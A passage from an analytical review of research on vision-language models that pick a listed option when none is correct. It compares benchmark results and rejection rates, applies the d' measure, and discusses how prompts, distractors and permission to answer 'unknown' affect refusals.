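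In a stress test on the open models, Tong and colleagues removed the correct option from every question, so that "none of the above" was always right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 28.9% of the time, GLM-4.1V-Thinking 55.1% and Cambrian-8B, the highest scorer, 60.7%. (The first version of the paper gave GLM-4.1V-Thinking 0.06%, a figure that the revision replaces.)

Random guessing would score about 24% on this test. Most questions have four options after one of the five is removed, which gives a 25% chance of guessing correctly, but the 14.57% that never had a correct option keep all five, which gives 20%. The 20 models averaged 26.6%, barely above chance, and ten scored below it. LLaMA-3.2 scored only 8.9%, so it was clearly avoiding the option.

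### Is Cambrian noticing, or just rejecting often?

Cambrian ranked first, but on the standard questions it chose "none of the above" 34% of the time, more than twice as often as it should have. When the correct answer was listed, it still chose "none of the above" 28.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

To separate noticing from mere willingness, Tong and colleagues borrow a measure called $d'$ from the psychology of perception. If $H$ is the share of faulty lists that a model rejects and $F$ is its false-rejection rate, then

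$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that rejects good and bad lists equally often has a $d'$ of 0, whether it does so 5% or 95% of the time. Higher values mean that it tells them apart better. The measure assumes that a model's inclination to reject follows bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of list, so small differences mean little.

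The researchers calculated $d'$ for the open models only. Applying their formula to the published rates gives the values for the larger ones:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Faulty lists rejected | False rejections | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.6% | 51.8% | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79.8% | 52.4% | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 38.4% | 3.1% | 1.6 |
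| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 78.6% | 43.5% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 78.6% | 47.4% | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.0% | 32.3% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| Cambrian-8B | 53.9% | 65.3% | 28.6% | 1.0 |

Cambrian distinguishes somewhat between faulty and good lists, rejecting faulty ones more than twice as often. But its $d'$ is below the open-model average of 1.15, and its high rejection rate comes mostly from a general tendency to reject lists, whether or not they are faulty.

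By the same calculation, Qwen3-VL-235B does better than its rejection rate suggests. It rejected far fewer faulty lists than the two Gemini models but made so few false rejections that it seems to tell the lists apart about equally well, with a higher threshold for rejecting. Its rejection rate was only two points above that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, as Tong and colleagues note, but it made half as many false rejections, so the larger model was better at telling the lists apart.

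Always putting "none of the above" in the same position can also distort results. In HumbleBench it is always the last option, which Ovis-2 tends to favour. When the researchers shuffled the options, Ovis-2's false rejections fell from 12.8% to 2.3% and its correct rejections from 33.0% to 19.3%. The order made little difference for most of the open models, and the average rejection rate for lists with no correct answer fell only from 25.7% to 24.2%.

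### Random noise and human volunteers

In another stress test, the researchers kept the questions but replaced every photograph with the same square of random grey pixels. This image supports none of the specific answers, so the model should always choose "none of the above". On average, the open models did so 54% of the time. Telling the models to rely strictly on visual evidence raised the average to 66%, though DeepSeek-VL2's rate fell from 71% to 6%.

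VILA1.5 chose "none of the above" for only 13% of the noise questions. It matched the original answer key 41% of the time without any picture, so it was answering largely from what is usually true of such scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" for 91% of the noise questions, but it rejected only 29% of the lists when it had a real photograph and the correct option was missing. The noise test is much easier because a model only has to notice that there is nothing to see, while with a real photograph it has to find a fault in each option.

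Five volunteers with university degrees answered some of the same questions. On standard items where "none of the above" was right, they chose it 67.5% of the time, while no model did so more than 52.5% of the time. But when the options included the correct answer, the volunteers picked it 68.1% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best model. Tong and colleagues conclude that people reject unsupported options considerably more reliably than models do.

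The evidence that people outperform the best model is weaker than it looks. Each volunteer saw only eight standard questions for which "none of the above" was right. People also wrongly rejected all the listed options more often than Gemini-3-Flash did, 7.6% against 3.3%. On these questions, $d'$, which measures sensitivity separately from willingness to reject, comes to about 1.9 for both. The human advantage may therefore come mostly from a greater willingness to choose "none of the above".

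The gap is clearer for the smaller models. When "none of the above" was the only right answer, the volunteers chose it 62% of the time and the open models averaged 24%, even though the volunteers saw a new distractor in place of the missing correct answer and the models had one option fewer. GLM-4.1V-Thinking came close to the volunteers, at 61%. The volunteers' low score also suggests that some questions are ambiguous. On 25 standard questions that all five volunteers answered, the majority answer matched the answer key on 21.

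HumbleBench has the most recent results for proprietary models on still images, but the newest models it covers, such as Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Haiku-5.5, are the faster, cheaper ones in their families. It is unknown how often the strongest models of late 2026 choose one of the listed options when none is correct.

### Similar and foreign distractors

Agriculture is a more practical test, because a grower's list of possible diseases may well omit the one on the leaf. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of diseases, pests, plant species and produce quality. The late-2026 revision covers eight recent open-weight models, all of which reason briefly before they answer. Its classification part has 9,161 images from 220 datasets. Each multiple-choice question lists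 up to four classes, followed by "None of the above" and "I don't know". The researchers withheld the true class in 30% of the questions.

They asked about every image twice, with different distractors. In the first version the distractors came from the same dataset, for example other diseases of the same crop. In the second they came from other datasets on the same kind of task, such as diseases of a different crop, which one can often rule out without studying the leaf. The table calls these "similar" and "foreign". All figures are percentages, and the first two columns for each version refer to questions without the correct class:

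| Model | Similar: rejects list | Similar: picks wrong class | Similar: false rejections | Foreign: rejects list | Foreign: picks wrong class | Foreign: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.3 | 57.7 | 18.2 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.1 | 56.4 | 16.2 | 57.2 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5 | 47.7 | 15.4 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 37.5 | 60.2 | 15.1 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 28.1 |
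| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 62.4 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 76.0 | 22.8 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Bolt | 35.0 | 58.5 | 14.8 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 25.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.7 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 25.3 | 41.3 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.2 | 39.9 | 32.5 | 66.5 | 29.8 | 49.4 |

With similar distractors, five of the eight models picked a wrong class clearly more often than they rejected the list, and MiniCPM was evenly split. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found even lower rejection rates, between 3% and 33.5%, when they tested mostly older models on their hard sets of birds, dogs and other lookalikes.

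With foreign distractors, seven of the eight models rejected more of the lists that lacked the right answer and more of those that contained it. If the true class were missing from 300 of 1,000 questions, Gemma-4-31B would make about 50 more correct rejections and 88 more false ones. The $d'$ formula, applied to the averaged rates, gives a mean of about 0.7 with either kind of distractor, so the models were no better at telling the two kinds of list apart.

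This seems to conflict with MM-UPD, where models generally handled incompatible lists better than absent answers. The difference probably comes from the questions that do have a right answer. MM-UPD pairs each incompatible list with an ordinary list of relevant options, so a model can pass by detecting that the options are out of place. Ranario and colleagues keep the unrelated distractors even when the right answer is present. For a tomato leaf, the correct tomato disease may be listed among diseases of wheat and grapes, and these unrelated options appear to make models more likely to reject the whole list.

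The figures for similar distractors matter more to users. Someone listing candidate diseases will choose ones that affect the crop in question, so a test with distractors from other crops overstates how often a model would detect that the correct answer is missing.

The "I don't know" option helped little. No model used it for more than 8.4% of its answers, and each used it about as often whether or not the correct class was on the list. When the researchers removed the option, Gemma-4-31B's rejection rate rose by 4.9 percentage points on lists without the correct class and by 5.6 points on lists with it. Many of its "I don't know" answers therefore became rejections regardless of whether the correct class was listed.

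Removing the list of options had a larger effect than changing the distractors. When the models had to name the class in their own words, accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points compared with the foreign-distractor version, so the list evidently helps them a good deal in finding the answer.

Across five random option orders, the models gave the same answer every time for only 27% to 57% of the questions with similar distractors. Overall accuracy hardly moved because changes in individual answers largely cancelled out. The models would fail many of these questions on a benchmark like MM-UPD, which requires the right answer in every rotation.

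### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

When a benchmark reports one accuracy figure for ordinary and absent-answer questions together, that figure is a weighted average. If $r$ is the share of absent-answer questions, $S$ the standard accuracy and $R$ the share of absent-answer questions that the model correctly rejects, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1 - r)\,S + r\,R.$$

The test designer chooses $r$. Ranario and colleagues used 30%, then repeated the experiment with 10% and 50% for seven of the models. The models see one question at a time and cannot know the mix of questions, so $S$ and $R$ should stay the same and only the weights should change. This was nearly true, as the formula predicted every change in accuracy to within 1.4 points.

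Applied to the results with foreign distractors, it gives the following percentages:

| Model | $S$ | $R$ | Overall, $r$ = 10% | Overall, $r$ = 30% | Overall, $r$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.4 | 57.1 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51.7 | 62.3 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 45.3 | 76.0 | 48.4 | 54.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 29.8 | 66.5 | 33.5 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
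| Always reject | 0 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Muse-Glimmer is well behind at 10%, level with the leaders at 30% and clearly first at 50%, even though the answers are the same at all three levels. At 50%, the program that always rejects would score higher than Ministral.

Qwen3.6 leads Muse-Glimmer by 8.1 points on ordinary questions and trails it by 18.9 on absent-answer ones. If $r$ is the share of absent-answer questions, the two models tie overall when $(1-r) \times 8.1 = r \times 18.9$, which gives $r$ = 30%. This is the benchmark's default share, so the models get the same overall score despite these differences.

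HumbleBench's ranking is just as sensitive to the share of questions whose correct answer is "none of the above". At the benchmark's actual share of 14.57%, Qwen3-VL-235B scores 76.0%, GPT-5 72.6% and Cambrian 55.6%. If the share were 50%, Cambrian would lead with 59.6%, ahead of Qwen3-VL-235B at 58.8% and GPT-5 at 58.4%, even though it wrongly chooses "none of the above" on more than a quarter of the questions that list the correct answer.

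Dual accuracy avoids the problem because it always pairs one ordinary question with one unsolvable version. However, a low score could mean that the model accepted faulty lists or that it got the ordinary questions wrong. Ranario and colleagues recommend reporting $S$ and $R$ separately, along with the rates of wrong picks and false rejections.

A user can also combine the separate figures with a realistic value of $r$. If a wildlife project's species list covers 98% of its photographs, $r$ is 2%. In 1,000 photographs, a model with Gemma-4-31B's rates for similar distractors would correctly reject the list for about 9 of the 20 unlisted animals and wrongly reject it for about 150 of the 980 listed ones.

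## Whether the model fails to see, to compare or to refuse

A rejection rate of 40% doesn't show why the model failed to reject the options in the other 60% of cases. It may have misread the picture, accepted a near match, or followed a prompt that asked for a letter. Researchers try to separate these causes by making one step trivially easy, or by changing one step and keeping the others the same. No experiment so far has cleanly isolated a single cause, and a few don't fully support the researchers' conclusions.

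### Stating the answer in the prompt

Miyai and colleagues took vision out of the problem by telling the model what the picture showed, using questions from MM-UPD. After a question about the number of cows, they told the model that the answer was three and asked for the option that "best fits the above answer". The options were two, four, eight and "none of the above". The model only had to find that "three" was not among the numbers and choose the last option.

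GPT-4o managed this for most of the abilities that the benchmark covers, and InternVL2 did fairly well. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did very badly, often choosing a wrong option even when they had been given the right answer. Miyai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and InternVL2 are limited by image understanding, while the other three have a fault on the language side.

The conclusion about the weaker models is more secure. A better image encoder would not help a model that reads "three" and answers "four". Some of these errors may occur because the prompt asks for the best fit and four is arguably close to three. Even then, the problem would be the prompt's wording or how the model follows it, not the model's vision.

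The test shows less about GPT-4o. Checking the word "three" against "two", "four" and "eight" is far easier than checking a photograph against several plausible descriptions, so the test removes most of the work of comparing as well as the need to see. GPT-4o's errors on real absent-answer questions could therefore come from failing to see or failing to compare. In the case where it described a relationship as predatory and then chose "competitive", it had seen the relationship correctly.

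The rejection rates for MM-UPD's incompatible lists support the same conclusion. LLaVA-OneVision-7B rejected these lists about as rarely as lists with close distractors, so refusing seems to be its main problem. GPT-4o rejected 70% of the incompatible lists without a hint, compared with 52% of the absent-answer lists, so it can refuse, but the closeness of the options affects how often it does.

Removing the images gives a cruder test of refusal. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints, includes a run without images. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B refused none of the 1,300 questions. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 that involved counting. Errors in perception can't explain answers given without an image. Gemma's results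 also suggest that a model's tendency to refuse can depend heavily on the type of question.

### The same videos under three requests

Wang and colleagues kept the visual material constant and changed the request. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions about videos, Video-MME, which covers many kinds of footage, and EgoSchema, which uses first-person recordings. The models normally received 64 frames from each video. The researchers first measured standard accuracy, then deleted the correct option and tested each model in three settings:

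- "None of the above" takes the place of the deleted option.
- The list contains only distractors, but the prompt tells the model to write "None of the above" if no option is correct.
- The list contains only distractors, and the prompt just asks for the letter of an option.

The last setting measures unprompted detection. A selection of the results, in percent:

| Model | Videos | Standard accuracy | Rejects, option offered | Rejects, instruction only | Rejects, unprompted |
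|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | EgoSchema | 72.0 | 60.6 | 52.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | EgoSchema | 65.6 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | EgoSchema | 68.9 | 27.5 | 34.6 | 0.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | EgoSchema | 79.2 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Video-MME | 68.9 | 33.9 | 43.6 | 2.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Video-MME | 64.3 | 40.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Video-MME | 67.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 0.7 |
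| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Video-MME | 63.7 | 19.9 | 61.7 | 0.0 |

The researchers tested Gemini-2.5-Pro only on EgoSchema and gave it the same videos and distractors in all three settings. A failure to see therefore can't account for the 59-point difference in its rejection rate between the first setting and the last.

Wang and colleagues take the near-zero unprompted rates as support for their proposed forced-choice bias. But the prompt in this setting requires an option letter, so a model that noticed no option was correct and followed the instruction would give the same output as one that noticed nothing. The unprompted rates therefore indicate what users will get, but they are poor evidence of whether the model noticed the problem.

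Obedience can't fully explain the failure either. When "none of the above" is on the list, a model can reject the other options and still follow the instruction, yet the 11 models tested on Video-MME chose it only 8% to 41% of the time. The position of the option didn't explain the low rate. When the researchers moved it through all four places for Qwen3-VL, the rate stayed between 18% and 30%.

Wang and colleagues write that most models do worse when they have to write the rejection themselves, and name Qwen2.5-Omni as the notable exception. Its 61.7% is hardly a success, because most of its replies ran on into invented user messages or endless repetition, whatever answer it gave. The paper's tables show other exceptions. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained 10 points on Video-MME and 7 on EgoSchema, Qwen3-VL gained 2 on EgoSchema, and Qwen2.5-VL gained a negligible 0.2 on both. MiMo-VL, by contrast,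 lost 32 points on Video-MME. Whether writing a rejection is harder than choosing one seems to depend on the model.

A more serious gap is that the study never offered "none of the above" alongside the correct answer. It therefore has no false-rejection rates, which are needed to compute a measure like the $d'$ of HumbleBench. A good deal of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 60.6% could reflect a general tendency to reject the options, whether or not one is correct.

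### When the model had already answered correctly

Wang and colleagues tested whether nine open models chose "none of the above" more often on Video-MME questions that they had answered correctly when the right option was listed. All nine did, with odds of rejection 2.7 to 5.5 times as high as on the other questions, so the rejections were not simply random.

Qwen3-VL's odds ratio of 5.5 makes the effect sound larger than it is. Combined with the model's overall rates, it means that Qwen3-VL rejected the options on about 23% of the questions it had answered correctly in the ordinary version and 5% of the others. For MiMo-VL, the best of the open models here, the figures are about 51% and 23%. So even when Qwen3-VL had chosen the right answer in the ordinary version, it failed to reject the remaining options more than three-quarters of the time when that answer was missing.

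Some of those right answers came by chance. Qwen3-VL would score its actual 67% if it could solve 56% of the questions and picked at random from four options on the rest. Even if all its rejections in the correct group came from questions it could solve, it would have rejected only about 28% of the lists for those questions. Poor vision plays some part, since the model rejected lists less often where it had answered wrongly, but it can't be the main reason for the failures on questions the model could solve.

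However, a model "could solve" an ordinary question just by scoring the correct option above the other three. It doesn't have to be able to name the answer without help or judge that the option is true. A model that only ranks options will look knowledgeable until the correct one is removed. So the split is evidence against a failure to see, but it doesn't rule out a failure to compare.

The researchers also compared six models' confidence, meaning the softmax probability of the chosen option, before and after the correct answer was deleted. The second list included "none of the above". The two confidence distributions overlapped heavily. For both Gemma 3 models, confidence in most answers stayed near 100%, and across all six models "none of the above" usually had a probability close to zero.

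When an option is deleted, a softmax redistributes its probability among the remaining options, so high confidence in a distractor is not surprising in itself. Here, however, "none of the above" was one of the remaining options, and it mostly did not receive that probability. The distractors won by clear margins. If the models detected a problem with the list but did not report it, the option scores showed no sign of this.

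Confidence was more informative in one experiment on still images. Hasanov and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.6's least confident answers into rejections, using a cutoff tuned on separate data. On MM-UPD's absent-answer questions, the best cutoffs raised dual accuracy from 24.6% to 41.3%. The rejection rate rose from 32.3% to 78.7%, while standard accuracy fell from 81.1% to 61.6%. That is a large loss of standard accuracy, but dual accuracy could not have risen so much if the model's confidence were unrelated to whether the answer was missing. The two studies differ in models, materials and prompts, so it is unclear which difference matters. A cutoff can also be useful even when the confidence distributions overlap a lot.

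Hasanov and colleagues then tested reluctance more directly. They identified patterns of internal activity that accompany correct uses of an "unanswerable" option, strengthened them, and weakened the patterns that accompany ordinary answers. Dual accuracy on absent answers rose only to 30.2%, which suggests that reluctance is not the only obstacle. Adding a constant to the rejection option's score, without using the model's internal activity, did better at 37.5%. The researchers suggest that absent answers pose a different task, in which the model has to verify a list of options, whereas their method mostly detects mismatches between image, question and options.

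### Close distractors and extra frames

Video-MME has two groups of questions about time, and the open models mostly did worse on them. On one of these, temporal perception, Qwen3-VL's standard accuracy was 80%, compared with 67% overall, but it chose "none of the above" for only 9% of the faulty lists, about half its overall rate. InternVL3's standard accuracy was also unusually high, at 73%, but it never rejected a faulty list. The temporal perception group is small, apparently 55 questions, since all the percentages are multiples of about 1.8.

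Wang and colleagues think the distractors are responsible. They used text-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, to measure how similar each distractor was to the deleted answer. The average similarity was 0.78 for temporal questions and 0.66 for the rest with one model, and 0.83 and 0.67 with another. The closest distractor on each list was also more similar to the deleted answer in the temporal questions.

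This correlation fits the idea that models settle for a near match, but the two groups of questions also differ in other ways. Two options that list the same events in a different order share almost all their words, so an embedding model rates them as nearly identical even if a viewer would not confuse them. Gemini-2.5-Flash also breaks the pattern, choosing "none of the above" for 40% of the temporal reasoning questions, compared with 34% overall.

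Giving the models more frames raised their standard accuracy but made them worse at detecting that the correct answer was missing. Gemma 3 12B chose "none of the above" for 30.9% of the lists without a correct answer when it saw 8 frames, 29.2% with 16 and 25.4% with 32. When it had to write the rejection itself, the rates were 24.5%, 18.4% and 11.8%. To test whether the longer input caused the decline, the researchers repeated the last of the 8 frames eight times. The rates barely changed (30.5% and 23.3%), so the decline seems to come from the additional content.

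If poor vision were the bottleneck, better visual evidence should have helped. Wang and colleagues propose that richer input strengthens the match between the video and the candidates, so the model scrutinizes the list as a whole less. Alternatively, a model with only 8 frames has weak evidence for every option and may reject more lists of all kinds, including lists that contain the correct answer. Extra frames would then make it reject less often without harming its ability to tell the two kinds of list apart. The missing false-rejection rates would settle which explanation is right.

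### Similar birds, unrelated dogs and blurred photographs

Atabuzzaman and colleagues come closer to isolating the comparison step. Given the same request, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the wrong answers on 3.2% of questions about similar birds and 100% of dog questions with unrelated distractors. "None of the above" was one of the options, so the model could choose it without disobeying the request. Neither a general inability to reject nor strict instruction-following can explain both rates.

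The remaining explanations are that the model fails to see or to compare. With the correct description on the list, the same model chose it 64.9% of the time, so it could often distinguish the birds well enough to rank the options. When the correct description was removed, it very rarely rejected the best remaining one. Adding the species names to the descriptions raised standard accuracy to 76.1% and rejection to 20.0%, but a gap between the two remained.

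These models favour long options, but the shortness of "none of the above" explains at most a small part of why it loses. Cutting the other descriptions to about half their length raised the rejection rate on birds only from 3.2% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 17.7% to 21.0% for InternVL2.5-8B.

Newer and larger models have the same difficulty in other settings. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) tests spatial reasoning for robots that see a scene from several cameras. GPT-5 answered 56% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 13% when "none of the above" was the right answer, and most other models scored nearly zero on those questions. The researchers distinguish relative similarity, which is enough to pick the best option, from absolute correctness, which a model needs to judge to reject them all. Since GPT-5 got 44% of the ordinary questions wrong, weak spatial perception probably contributed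 too.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the photographs heavily to see what happens when vision fails. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's standard accuracy on birds fell from 64.9% to 35.7%. They then added "none of the above" as a fifth option, with the correct description still on the list. InternVL2.5-8B chose it 85% to 97% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 5% to 10% of the time.

Formally, those are all false rejections, though rejecting is sensible when the bird can't be made out. With clear photographs, InternVL2.5-8B rejected fewer than a fifth of the lists that had no right answer. It readily rejected the options when the picture showed little, but when the picture was clear and a description nearly matched, it usually chose that description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed a similar contrast on HumbleBench's noise images, which makes its low rejection rate on blurred birds a little puzzling. Perhaps a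 blurred bird, unlike grey noise, still has enough colour and shape to favour one description.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

The same study provides the most direct look inside a model, using a technique called the logit lens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, then scores candidates for the next token. The researchers applied that final scoring step to the vectors at every layer, scoring only the option letters. This gives a rough picture of which answer the model would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer.

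In one experiment, a model answered 200 bird questions in which the correct description was short and the three distractors were long. In the first layers, all the options had probabilities near 25%. From layer 14 on, the model steadily favored a long distractor on the average question, and in the median case its answer stopped changing at layer 24. The model got 144 of the 200 questions wrong. In those, the late layers gave each long distractor about 31% and the correct option 10%. In the 56 it got right, the correct option reached 73%. Blurring the photographs made the long distractors take over earlier, at layer 11 instead of layer 19 in the median error.

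Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that the early layers hold enough visual evidence, but that the late layers suppress it in favour of a learned preference for longer options. If so, the model identifies the right answer and then discards it. Another of their experiments makes this doubtful. They replaced the final answer with the one from layers 5 to 12 when the two differed in a way that fitted a length bias. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% where the correct option was short, but fell from 93.4% to 24.7% where it was long.

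Suppose a randomly drawn letter replaced the early layers' choice and overruled the final answer whenever its option was shorter. This would correct a quarter of the errors on the short-answer questions, for an accuracy of about 45%. It would also turn three-quarters of the correct answers on the long-answer questions into errors, leaving an accuracy of about 23%. Both figures are very close to those observed, so this method detects hardly any information in the early layers about which bird was in the picture. The layers may hold that information in a form that the final scoring step can't decode. The blur results do show that clear images delay the preference for length, so visual evidence has some influence on the outcome. But the layer data don't establish that the model had the right answer and then lost it.

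The study tested only questions that listed the correct option, so its results apply to missing answers only by inference. Without that option, the model has no correct description to suppress. The study did not include the equivalent experiment, which would track the score of "none of the above" through the layers as the distractors become more similar.

### Permission to answer "unknown"

Most of the evidence that obedience is a cause comes from prompts that allow the model to decline. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) attribute many confident errors to a tendency to follow instructions strictly. They had described the experiments in a 2025 preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*

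In one example, the researchers showed the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B a tangle of random lines, presented it as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and asked the model to classify it as normal or abnormal. The model described a regular rhythm with all the expected waves and answered "normal". When the researchers added a sentence that allowed "unknown" for anything that did not look like an ECG, the same model described a geometric figure with intersecting lines and answered "unknown".

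The image had not changed, so the encoder must have passed on enough information for the model to recognise that it was not an ECG. The request changed the model's description of the image as well as its final answer. A false description in a model's written reasoning may therefore result from the demand for an answer rather than from poor vision. This is only one example, however, and the added sentence both gave the model permission to refuse and suggested that the picture might not be an ECG.

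In a larger test, the researchers asked the models to sort 3,000 photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. None of the classes was right for 1,200 of them, so this was close to an absent-answer test with ten distractors. The researchers prompted the models to label such images "unknown". Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 96.7% of them and GPT-4o-mini 97.4%, and the published precision figures imply false-rejection rates of about 1% and 2%, respectively. Llama 3.2 11B did worst, rejecting 71.8%.

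Models mostly rejected far fewer of the absent-answer questions in MM-UPD and HumbleBench, probably because the distractors there were usually closer to the correct answer. The models can say "unknown" when they have permission and the options are easy to dismiss, such as "ship" or "frog" for a photograph of a teapot. The results table has no matching run without the sentence giving permission, so it does not show how much that sentence contributed.

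Wang and Nalisnick ran both versions on 1,000 photographs with increasing amounts of visual noise. Without permission to decline, accuracy dropped sharply as the noise grew. With it, the models declined more of the noisy images and were much more accurate on those they still classified. Some of the larger models hardly needed the extra sentence. Given a very noisy photograph of a cat, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4o-mini replied that none of the classes applied, while smaller models offered labels such as "dog" and "automobile". The bias towards obedience evidently varies between models.

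Another variation tested whether the models fail to see what is in an image or fail to use what they see. The researchers asked for only the label in one run and for a description of the image followed by the label in another, with permission to reject the options in both. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 21.5% of the images outside the ten classes in the first run and 91.7% in the second. For Llama 3.2 the rates were 49.2% and 89.7%. Both models could extract the information they needed from the image, but used it only after describing the image in words. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describing the image first made almost no difference.

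Two studies of questions without option lists suggest the same thing. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tested five models on questions that could refer to any of several things in a picture. By default, every model committed to a single answer at least 95.8% of the time on one set of photographs. Asking the models to list the visible candidates first helped, though very unevenly, and in many replies they listed several valid candidates but still chose one.

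*From Knowing to Abstaining* covers questions that the image can't answer. Eight open models declined to answer an average of 11.4% of them when asked directly, but labelled 78.0% unanswerable when asked to judge whether they could be answered. The models also labelled about 23% of the answerable questions unanswerable. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the internal vectors separated the two kinds of question well even while the model was answering directly, though the model may not use that signal. These questions lack evidence in the image rather than a correct option on a list, so they support the obedience account of absent answers only by analogy.

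Allowing a model to refuse can also lead it to reject valid inputs. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 500 tangles of random lines with 1,000 genuine ECGs and allowed the answer "unknown". GPT-4o-mini rejected every tangle, but its rejections had a precision of only 36% because it also rejected about 890 of the real ECGs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected about 760 of them. The prompt is partly responsible, because it allowed "unknown" for any signal that the model could not classify as normal or abnormal, and a model that can't read ECGs may have applied that instruction literally. The older and smaller Qwen2-VL-7B got almost everything right, so larger models were not reliably better.

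Permission to decline barely helped with galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick took 5,000 telescope images that volunteers had sorted by shape, including many on which the volunteers disagreed. The models became less accurate as disagreement increased, but rarely used the option to decline where it would have helped. To find out why, the researchers had the models caption each image 20 times and measured how much the captions varied. For noisy everyday photographs, the captions varied more as the noise increased, and most for the images that the models went on to reject. For galaxies, the captions varied by about the same amount however much the volunteers had disagreed. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lack the specialist knowledge to recognise an ambiguous galaxy. If so, the models fail to see the ambiguity, and changing the prompt will not give them the knowledge they need.

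## How it differs from hallucination in open-ended visual questions

A VLM shown a photograph of rain and asked "What kind of weather is depicted?" without options can answer "rainy". If it answers "sunny", it has produced the false answer itself. When the question comes with the options sunny, windy and snowy, the person who wrote the list has supplied three false answers, and the model only has to select one.

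### How a model invents an answer

The language prior, meaning the expectations about likely words that a model absorbs from text, is part of the explanation. For example, in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed a VLM a clock whose time nobody could read. The model answered "approximately 10:10" when told to transcribe the time accurately. It gave the same time after a more insistent prompt, and remarked that clock advertisements often use it. After an even stronger prompt, it answered 9:07. Ten past ten is a sensible guess about pictures of clocks in general, but nothing in this picture supported it.

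Objects that usually appear together have a similar effect. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to separate it from poor vision and from misleading questions. For each of several thousand everyday photographs, they looked for an absent object that normally accompanies the objects in the picture. They measured how strongly two objects $a$ and $b$ go together by their pointwise mutual information,

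$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is positive when the two appear together more often than chance would predict. They added up the values for all the objects present and chose the absent object with the highest total. For a baseball game, it was a baseball cap.

Each photograph came with four questions. For the baseball game, the first three were whether the image contained a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated to the scene) or a baseball cap (absent but likely in such a scene). The fourth was what logo appeared on the batter's cap, which falsely assumed that the batter wore one. Qwen2-VL-7B was right about 92.5% of the present objects, 97.9% of the unrelated absent objects and 86.8% of the absent objects that were likely in the scene, but it rejected the false assumption in only 59.3% of questions of the fourth kind. For Molmo-7B, the four figures were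 97.5%, 85.6%, 61.2% and 29.1%.

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that these models perceive images well enough and that the wording of the question misleads them most. The result is a little less clear than that, because a likely object may also be harder to rule out by eye. A batting helmet, for example, looks more like a cap than like a statue. The question format also differs. The first three questions invite "yes" or "no", so the truthful reply is one of the two expected answers, whereas the logo question requires the model to contradict the person asking. Some of the drop from 86.8% to 59.3% may come from no longer having "no" as an expected answer, much as a faulty list becomes harder to reject without a none-of-the-above option.

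A model can even give an answer after stating in its reasoning that the object is absent. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about absent objects, includes a case in which a model was asked for the position of a licence plate. Its reasoning stated that there was no plate, but it still gave a position, using the most plausible substitute in the picture.

The false assumption can also be that an image was provided. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models on visual questions in 20 categories with the images removed. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

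Inventing a falsehood and endorsing one differ in degree, according to how much of the false answer the model supplies. In the missing-image test, the model makes up the whole answer. In the logo question, the questioner supplies the cap and the model adds the logo. With a closed list, the questioner supplies the whole answer and the model only selects it.

### The rain question asked both ways

| | Asked openly | Asked with "sunny", "windy" and "snowy" |
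|---|---|---|
| Source of the falsehood | The model composes it | The question writer lists it and the model selects it |
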